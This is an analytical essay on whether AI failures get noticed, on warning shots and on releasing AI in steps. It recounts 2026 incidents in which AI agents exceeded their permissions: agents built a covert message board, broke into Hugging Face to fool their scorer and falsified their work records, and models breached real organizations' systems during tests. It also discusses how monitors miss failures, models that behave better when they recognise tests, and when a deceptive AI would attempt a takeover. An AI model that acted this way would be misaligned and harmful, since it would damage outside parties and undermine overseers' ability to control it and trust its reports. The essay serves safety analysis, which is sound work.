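The company presents this as a success for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using the lessons from each step to make the next one safer. Detection succeeded, since a limited trial exposed failures that the tests had missed. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because the replay used the same incidents that had guided the repair. Chen and colleagues' experiments showed that a repair can look much better on the cases that guided it than on new ones. The renewed use is a better check, but it covers only a matter of weeks.

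OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, the day its investigators connected its models to a much larger failure. OpenAI has not identified the long-running model as the cause, so the larger failure does not show that this repair failed, but it does show that OpenAI had not protected all its other work in the same way.

### Warnings that staff did not connect

The larger failure was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May 12, when OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. An agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Such notes grew into an improvised message board. On May 26, an agent reached the internet without permission.

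An internal team saw signs of both problems in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using the message board. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents crashed the shared service.

The next day, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. But the people leading this response didn't know that the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant, so the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents had built a new board, and on July 11 they began breaking into Hugging Face.

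Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI investigated another alert on July 19 and made the connection the next day. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. By then Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

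So somebody at OpenAI had observed the behavior within about two weeks of the first note. The repair loop failed at the next condition, finding the cause. The July 5 repair dealt with a crashed service and some exposed credentials, but it didn't address why the agents had built a message board.

OpenAI later found several reasons. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. Since the first repair changed none of this, agents still had reasons to build a new board.

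OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the failure was visible in written reasoning that OpenAI could have monitored but did not. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident, so the monitors it had at the time might have caught less.

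The later repairs were much broader. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. This applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI also now rewards models in training for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27, when staff saw a warning and let the evaluation continue.

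### Breaches that nobody was looking for

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs. By July 24 the company had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organizations.

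Each model had been doing an exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. Anthropic told the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. Although this outside safeguard caught the package quickly, nobody traced it to an AI model until Anthropic read its own records.

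Those records had been available all along, and the search took two days. The office of US Representative Casar argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing gives some support to that criticism, since Anthropic started looking only after another company had disclosed a similar failure.

Irregular had also tested Google's Gemini. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed on September 18 that the model had accessed three companies' protected systems in May. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google told reporters it had detected the incidents in July. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular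 informed Google at the end of July.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular regards the breaches in its tests of models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue. Irregular told all four companies in late July. They informed the public separately, and Google did so last, after The Wall Street Journal had reported on the incidents.

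OpenAI's review of its earlier activity turned up another case, from June 18. During an internal evaluation, an agent looking for figures on public medical spending had entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to August 11. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that an investigation will examine why government systems did not detect the breach.

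OpenAI notified the agency on September 10, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company blamed the delay on the time it spent validating and investigating the facts. The notice went to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that staff read it on September 11 but did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22. Until the email arrived, the agency had no reason to look for the weakness the agent had used.

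The evidence of all three failures was in records that nobody had searched, so training did not have to make the failures harder to see. The companies had reasons to look and still took months, which is a problem for the hopeful premise that people have such reasons. The cases also give little support to Wentworth's explanation, because he expects failures to survive when people look and do not see them. The failures also kept happening before anyone knew. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal more than three weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models repeated the same kind of breach for months.

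### Which failures were adversarial

The GPT-4o case is the clearest blind failure, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to exploit the difference between being liked and being helpful.

The Hugging Face attack was adversarial. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it on OpenAI's premises for METR, which tests AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

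The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, which they wrongly believed the scorer would read to check how they had reached an answer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This was adversarial in the sense used here, because the agents knew what the measure was and deliberately tried to corrupt it. As far as the evidence shows, they were trying to pass a test rather than gain power later, so it was not scheming. The habit may also have arisen blindly, from training that happened to reward cheating.

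Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. The company first attributed them mainly to the faulty test setup, because its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgment and now attributes the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The assessment is most critical of Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package. Researchers restarted it from points in the original session and gave it clearer signs that the outside systems were real. It mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. But it never tried to conceal what it had done or pursued anything beyond the exercise. Its behavior falls somewhere between an honest mistake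 and a deliberate violation, much like the motivated reasoning that Greenblatt suspects in his own agents.

The open internet connection was not the whole cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online.

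Google does not consider its cases misalignment, and points out that Gemini stopped by itself. Google may be right, but Anthropic first reached a similar verdict, and changed it only after experiments that went well beyond reading what the models had written. Google has not published a comparable analysis, so it remains unclear whether its cases were misalignment.

The Medicare case is also unclear. OpenAI has said its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", but this doesn't show whether the agent understood that it had no permission. The long-running model knew it was getting around a safeguard and told its user so, which one could call adversarial toward the safeguard but honest with the user.

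The adversarial case came to light nine days after the attack began, whereas the Medicare, Anthropic and Google cases took months. One would expect the opposite if intent mattered most. Scale is a simpler explanation. The Decoder cites a Hugging Face analysis that counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, which are much harder to miss than one agent entering a statistics portal. The table leaves out the adversarial failures that agents hid successfully, so it does not show that such failures are easier to detect.

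### Failures missing from the record

A failure enters the public record only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI system and discloses it. Google's cases nearly went undisclosed. Qazinform reports that Google saw no need to make them public, because the model's own safety mechanisms had stopped it.

Outside investigators face a related difficulty. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting independent researchers in future. They say this influenced some of their choices in drafting and redacting their own report, though they stand by its conclusions.

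Lists of known incidents also omit many successful repairs, because developers fix many faults before release and rarely publish accounts of them. Such lists therefore cannot show what share of failures is visible, so neither side of the dispute can settle it by counting cases.

Known cases also make discovery look faster than it is. Suppose 100 failures begin on the same day, and people find 50 of them after one month and the other 50 after five years. At the end of the first year, the record contains 50 failures that all took one month to find. The average delay for all 100 is 30.5 months, but nobody can calculate it until the rest are found.

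A record like this can change as more transcripts are found. Anthropic's July report covered incidents going back to April. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found some that its first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January, which raised the longest known delay from about three months to about seven.

The number of cases from the summer of 2026 also reflects how hard people were looking. Anthropic's search and OpenAI's review both followed the attack on Hugging Face, so the sudden rise in disclosures doesn't show that failures became more common then. Some of the failures had happened long before and might have stayed unknown if the agents at Hugging Face had attracted less attention.

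### Estimating how many failures remain

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, sometimes lets developers estimate how many failures they have missed. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If half of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

Suppose that two teams independently review the same records. The first finds 40 failures, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, so it seems to catch about half of all failures. Its 30 failures should then be about half of the total:

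estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different failures, so about ten remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the first team found it. In practice, some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 failures, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each team finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 40 failures, and on average 25 appear on both lists. The estimated total is (40 × 40) / 25 = 64. The teams have found 55 different failures, so they would conclude that nine remain, when in fact 45 do.

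Failures that neither team can recognize are worse, because another 1,000 of them would not change either list or the estimate. The estimate will be too high, on the other hand, if the teams divide the work and each looks mainly where the other does not, because few failures will then appear on both lists.

Anthropic's experience shows how the method could easily give false comfort. After finding the fourth incident, the company ran a second search, covering about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The first search had found three incidents, all of which also appeared in the second. Treating the two searches as independent gives an estimated total of (3 × 4) / 3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents were missed.

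Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the searches were not independent, because the same company designed both and knew by the second what kind of incident it was looking for. The wide search is good evidence that Anthropic's records contain few other serious breaches of this kind, but much weaker evidence about failures that do not involve the internet.

Using a model as the reviewer may add a shared blind spot. Anthropic tested several monitors on the original incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior, but a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Two reviews that relied on such monitors could agree and both be wrong.

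METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. Its staff already know about the four breaches, so finding them again would reveal little about how many others exist. They could learn more by searching a sample of transcripts for other kinds of misconduct before seeing what Anthropic found in the same sample, then comparing the results.

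## What each view implies for warning shots

A developer who finds an incident in old transcripts can repair the system, and the incident may also change how other people see the danger. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming but survivable AI failure that could prompt people to act before a worse one. Some people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe say they will take the risk seriously once they see a warning shot. This is reasonable only if warnings are likely to come in time and people are likely to respond well.

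### What each view predicts

Suppose ten milder failures of the same kind come before every serious one, and people notice each of them with probability *v*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one warning is then

1 − (1 − *v*)^10.

On the hopeful view, *v* is fairly high for blind failures because nothing is hiding them. If *v* is 30%, the chance of at least one warning is 97%, and people will get three warnings on average. On this view, only a scheming system could make *v* very small.

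Wentworth's argument implies that *v* can be very small even if no AI is scheming, because training has already removed the failures people notice. If *v* is 2%, the chance of a warning is 18%. It may be lower still if a single blind spot makes people tend to miss all ten failures together.

Any warning that does arrive may be hard to interpret. Leaded gasoline did a little harm to a great many people over decades, and in Christiano's scenario the official measures mostly improve while life gets worse. Because harm like this is delayed, spread across many people or open to dispute, there may never be a single event to respond to.

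On the graded view, some failures are easy to see and others are hard to see. If ten mild failures have a *v* of 30% and another ten have a *v* of 2%, people will notice an average of 3 from the first group and 0.2 from the second. About 94% of the warnings will concern failures that are easy to see, although the two kinds are equally common. Anyone who sets priorities by counting warnings will neglect the failures that are hard to see.

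The value of *v* also affects how much we can conclude from a period in which no one notices a failure. If *v* is 30%, ten failures would all go unnoticed only 3% of the time, so seeing none is good evidence that ten did not happen. But all ten would go unnoticed 82% of the time if *v* is 2%, and seeing none would then tell us very little.

### Whether a deceptive AI would show itself early

Scheming AI systems could hide the failures that would serve as warnings, but early ones might hide them badly. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that this kind of deception probably won't produce a warning shot. He expects the advanced AI systems in use at any one time to be copies of each other or closely related. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organizations will use an existing model, and competitors will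 imitate the method that produced it. If the first such model is deceptive and training fails to reveal this, its copies can wait and then act together in a way that people can't undo.

In the discussion below *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a critic replied that this would require AI systems as a group to jump suddenly from barely being able to deceive anyone to coordinating a takeover. If they improve gradually, the critic expected clumsy attempts along the way. For example, an AI might carry out a deceptive plan and get caught, or might face replacement and try a plan that it knows will probably fail.

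Whether an AI facing replacement would act early depends partly on whether its successors would share its aims. Suppose an AI cares only about taking over eventually and gets one attempt. Let *p* be its chance of success now, *q* its chance of success later, and *s* the chance that it, or a successor with the same aims, is still running then. It acts now if *p* > *s* × *q*. If *q* is 60% and *s* is 10%, it acts once *p* exceeds 6%, and most attempts at those odds would fail. If *s* is 90%, it waits until *p* exceeds 54%. Hubinger thought that a replacement would probably also be deceptive and have similar goals, which makes *s* high. The critic saw no reason why different models should have the same misaligned goals.

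Another participant defended Hubinger's conclusion without assuming a jump. They distinguished three abilities that might all improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. But if an AI becomes good at deception and judgment first, it will not try to take over until it is likely to succeed, so its first attempt will probably work. Similarly, a ship's captain might get no warning of a mutiny, even though the crew's anger has grown slowly, because the sailors know to keep quiet until enough of them have joined.

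The critic accepted that there might be no failed attempt to take over the world, but expected AI systems to deceive people for smaller gains first. For instance, an AI might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money, as people are well known to do. The critic gave rough probabilities for different warnings, assuming that progress was gradual and that nobody had solved the problem by the time systems capable of such harm were doing a significant amount of work.

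| Kind of warning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage or loss of trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Something the law would punish | An AI system running a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI system blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | An AI system tries to kill or overpower humanity and does not succeed | 20% |

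The attack on Hugging Face resembles the second row, since a person who broke into a company's systems could face prosecution. The attack supports the critic's prediction that AI systems would misbehave for small gains before they could do anything worse. It is much weaker evidence about schemers, since the agents do not seem to have been scheming.

The breaches during Anthropic's tests are relevant to the claim that good judgment comes early. Claude Mythos 5 could attack real systems but was slow to recognize that they were real. A model that misreads its situation this badly might also move against its developers too soon to succeed. But Claude Mythos 5's mistake helped it finish its assigned exercise, so a model might reason more carefully about a plan that depended on not getting caught.

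The participants disagreed partly because they defined "warning shot" differently. The critic counted anything that could lead experts to agree on a danger, including a fault found during training, and regarded the circling boat as a minor warning shot. Hubinger counted only cases where a model in real use had caused obvious harm. He compared the difference to that between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example. The participant who separated the three abilities had assumed that a warning shot would have to kill someone or cost millions of dollars. Experts may therefore see many warnings in laboratories while the public sees none.

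### Models that recognize tests

A laboratory test can give a warning only if the model misbehaves during it, and a model that recognizes the test might behave well. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. After OpenAI's o3 model learned to reason about rules against such behavior, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

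However, the models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave 2.8% of the time. If a later version with the same two rates recognizes 95% of tests, they will see it misbehave only 1.45% of the time. Misbehavior will seem to have fallen by almost half, although the model behaves as before in real use.

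Developers reward good behavior in training and testing, so a model may learn to behave well in similar situations without aiming to deceive anyone. The hopeful view is therefore wrong if it holds that only scheming can remove warnings from the laboratory. But a model that learns this will still misbehave in ordinary use, where users and monitors may notice, whereas a schemer has a reason to behave well there too until it can win.

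### Whether people would recognize a warning

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or a minor bug that developers can easily patch. His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened to kill people or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people found the threats funny and turned them into memes. Similar personas later appeared in other companies' models, but by then people were used to them.

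Gwern connects this with the normalization of deviance, in which people stop worrying about a fault because it keeps happening without doing harm. Reports on industrial accidents usually list many earlier warnings, which people had reasons to ignore at the time. OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face attack, when they let the evaluation continue after an alert.

An alarming incident can be evidence that AI is very dangerous even if it causes no harm. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous. Suppose also that the chance of an alarming incident by now was 90% if AI is very dangerous and 30% if it is only slightly dangerous. Seeing one then makes the first possibility three times as likely as the second. If 5% of such incidents turn into disasters when AI is very dangerous, and almost none do otherwise, the lack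 of a disaster lowers that ratio only from 3 to 2.85. The person should now be about 74% confident that AI is very dangerous. Someone who considers only the lack of harm will instead become slightly less worried.

Gwern also objects that people who promise to act after a warning shot rarely specify what would count as one, so they can dismiss each event as it happens. They could partly solve this by writing down in advance which events would change their minds and what they would do in response, though they might still find reasons to make an exception.

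### Doubts that a clear warning would help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the world to stop trying to build superintelligent AI, doubt that people would respond well even to a clear warning. They explain why in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

One of their reasons is that AI developers can't learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer simply retrains it until the behavior becomes rare. OpenAI did better than that when it investigated the Hugging Face attack and identified several causes, but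 it still explained the agents' behavior mainly through their training and surroundings, whereas NASA could point to the part that had failed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any obvious disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligent one would not fail. People might then learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

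Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest research, which makes viruses deadlier or easier to spread. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted around the world. A shock can also produce a drastic response against the wrong target. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some American officials had already wanted to do.

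These examples show that a good response to a warning is not automatic, but not that it is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves praise aviation, where every crash leads to a detailed investigation and fatal accidents now occur less than once in 20 million flight hours. Aviation authorities had the expertise and the power to act on what they learned. The comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to prepare before a warning comes, since officials in a crisis tend to adopt policies that have already been worked out.

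### Which warnings could lead to limits on AI

A frightening event can lead to limits on AI only if people notice it, blame AI for it, and decide they want AI development to slow down. Many such events would fail at least one of these conditions.

| Event | Would people notice? | Would they blame AI? | Would they want to slow AI down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone started with AI's help | Yes | Perhaps not, since its origin might never become clear | Perhaps not, since AI might help to fight it |
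| An AI-assisted cyberattack on essential services | Yes, if it disrupts daily life | Probably | Unclear, since defenders would want AI too |
| A large military advantage from AI | Only partly, because of secrecy | Yes | Probably not, since rivals would want the same advantage |
| A slow decline in the quality of advice or decisions | Perhaps not for years | Only after a long dispute | Only weakly, if people have come to rely on AI |

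The attention a cyberattack gets seems to depend more on how much it disrupts ordinary life than on how advanced it is. In 2021, criminals held Colonial Pipeline's billing systems for ransom. The company stopped pumping fuel, and the White House got involved because of the resulting shortages across the southeastern United States. A 2015 cyberattack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was more advanced, but it made little impression outside the security community.

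The last row of the table describes the kind of failure Wentworth and Christiano fear most, and it does badly on all three questions. Optimization can therefore weaken a warning without hiding the harm completely. If the harm builds gradually, people may get used to each small change before they notice the total.

### What forecasters expected a warning to do

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports a 2023 study in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12%.

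The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer was expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The skeptics said that real demonstrations would influence them more than theoretical arguments, but the small expected reduction suggests that even an important demonstration may leave most of the disagreement in place.

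The study also covered escalating warning shots, in which AI killed many people or caused a great deal of damage. The concerned group would lower its estimate of existential risk if these occurred, mostly because its members expected society to respond. This makes sense if the response would reduce the risk by more than the event, as evidence of danger, would raise the estimate. Oddly, it also implies that the estimate should rise if no warning shot occurs. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 25%, gives a warning shot a 50% chance, and would lower the estimate to 15% after one. To be consistent, the forecaster must put the risk at 35% if none occurs.

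Some evidence suggests that public attention affects such estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of six concerned participants who became less worried during the project attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. But the expected effect may depend on the kind of warning. In a separate study, the same institute got a different result when it asked about AI taking over administrative power, without specifying deaths or damage. The institute suggested that experts might expect a weaker response to such an event, or think it harder to recover from. Only four to six experts answered each question in that study, so the difference may mean little.

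### How people responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 partly test these predictions. Several responses were repairs, or pauses to allow repairs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which resumed on August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

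OpenAI paused training again in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the trigger was an agent in training that got around an internet restriction on September 20 and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

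These decisions count against the strongest form of Gwern's argument. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch over incidents that had killed nobody, and it became more cautious as the incidents continued. But internal alerts in May and June did not have this effect. OpenAI made the larger changes only after Hugging Face had announced the breach and other people were watching.

Changes in policy were weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

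On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on AI, and the American side announced a channel for discussing incidents.

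Little has followed so far in October. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reports that Trump chose Jay Clayton on October 4 to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", and the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk the next day. Neither step by itself requires developers to change anything. It is too early to judge the political response, since laws usually take much longer than a few months to pass. Some of these steps may also be responses to the speed of AI progress as much as to the incidents.

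The responses also dealt mainly with agents that broke out of their restrictions. Such events have a date, a victim and an obvious connection to AI. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in wide public use in 2025, but it led mostly to repairs at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky and Soares noted that flattery was still a problem that August. The comparison is imperfect because political attention to AI was lower then, but it fits the graded view's prediction that people will respond most to the failures that are easiest to see. Pauses and internet restrictions do little about a model that exaggerates its results to a user who can't check them.

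## What each view implies for releasing AI in steps

OpenAI has defended iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from each release, as a way to make its models safer. A company can learn only from the failures that a release reveals, so the value of the practice depends on how many failures people can see.

### The case for releasing in steps

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explains that it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive suddenly, so it practiced for that moment by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. For example, it held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, similar enough that it can learn about each one from the one before. Releasing a model shows how people use and misuse it in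 practice, gives society time to adapt, and guides research on safeguards for its successor.

OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and accepts that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release things the model had made instead of the model itself.

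Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the document's burden of proof, which he said tips the company toward releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). On the hopeful view, that rule is tolerable because a dangerous fault would usually produce such evidence. If Wentworth is right, training removes the evidence, and a company that withholds a model only when it has such evidence will release almost everything.

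### Mowshowitz's objections and a reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but doubts that progress will stay smooth enough for it to keep working. He thinks there have already been several jumps, plausibly including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He expects that at some later jump safety methods will stop working just as failures become much more dangerous, because greater capability causes both.

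He also draws a different lesson from GPT-2, which is that when capability is growing exponentially, a company that won't risk acting too early will act too late. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, but nobody knew what people would do with it. Holding it back let the company find out while it could still change course. No harm followed, but that was clear only in hindsight.

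OpenAI plans to stack several layers of defense, so that a serious failure has to get past all of them. Mowshowitz replies that "in a crisis, all relevant correlations go to 1", since a model able to get around one layer can probably get around the others. Suppose safety training and four further layers each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail once in 100,000 cases. Mowshowitz thinks that when the stakes are high, the four further layers may protect only as much as one independent layer, in which case all five would fail once in 100 cases.

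His condition for supporting the practice is that a company use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

OpenAI gave the best reply after the episode of the long-running model, when it argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. If jumps happen, a company that keeps its models away from real work loses one of its few ways of noticing them. Holding a model back also doesn't stop development, so the eventual release may be a larger step.

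This is a good argument for letting people use a model before anyone fully understands it, but it doesn't show that those people should be the public. OpenAI's staff found the long-running model's failures during limited, monitored use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on research models that OpenAI had no plans to release, so the steps have to start during training, because starting with public release would have been too late.

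### What a release program would need

On the hopeful view, the most important thing is to notice and reverse failures quickly. The developer needs many users, an easy way for them to complain, an earlier version ready to restore, and staff with the authority to restore it. It should also keep the model on its own computers, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Mowshowitz argues that a company can responsibly move much faster with such a closed release, because it has better options when something goes wrong.

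Wentworth's argument implies that reacting quickly helps little when nobody notices the failure. A developer who accepts this argument would set aside some ways of observing the model and never use them for training or for choosing between versions. Before releasing the model, the developer would also want to know why a fault had disappeared, because correcting whatever rewarded the fault justifies more confidence than a better benchmark score does. Applied strictly, this standard would hold back most current models, since developers can rarely explain why a fault disappeared.

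On the graded view, the developer has to estimate what it has missed and choose the next step accordingly. Suppose staff use a model in *n* monitored sessions, the monitors would notice a share *v* of serious failures, and they notice none. A standard rule of thumb then gives, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the failure rate of about

3 / (*n* × *v*).

With 100,000 sessions, the results are as follows.

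| Share of failures noticed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in the next 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 50% | 6 in 100,000 | 600 |
| 2% | 150 in 100,000 | 15,000 |

The same rule limits the size of the next step. If the developer could cope with ten failures and its monitors notice half of all failures, it should allow no more than about 167,000 further sessions before checking again. If a single failure would be irreversible and the developer will accept only a 1% chance of one, the limit is about 167 sessions. A clean trial can therefore justify wider use when people can recover from the failures. For irreversible failures it is almost never enough, and the developer needs another reason for confidence, such as an understanding of the causes.

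The calculation also assumes that later sessions resemble the trial and that the developer knows *v*. The developer can estimate *v* by planting known failures and counting how many the monitors catch, but the estimate covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

### Enough rounds before the deadline

Even if every release teaches something, there may not be time for enough of them, because trial and error has to make AI safe before the first failure that nobody can undo. This deadline argument is harder to answer because each new model brings new faults for developers to fix.

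In a simple example, each round repairs half of the existing faults and the next model adds ten. A system that starts with 100 faults has 60 after one round, 40 after two and 30 after three. The number never falls below 20, because at that point each round repairs ten faults and adds ten. In general, if each round repairs a share *r* of the existing faults and the next model adds *a* more, the number settles at *a*/*r*. If models change twice as much between rounds and gain 20 faults each time, it settles at 40.

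Pausing development while repairs continue sets *a* to zero, and 20 faults become ten, then five. This is the best case for a pause, but repairs work only on faults that people can find. If each new model also added one fault that nobody could see, the hidden faults would increase by one each round, and a pause would leave them all in place.

Releasing a model can also shorten the time left to prepare. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* described the complaint that entertaining chatbots "burn timeline" in this way. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a starting gun and says it greatly increased spending on AI. The objection was probably stronger then than it is for one more model in a crowded market.

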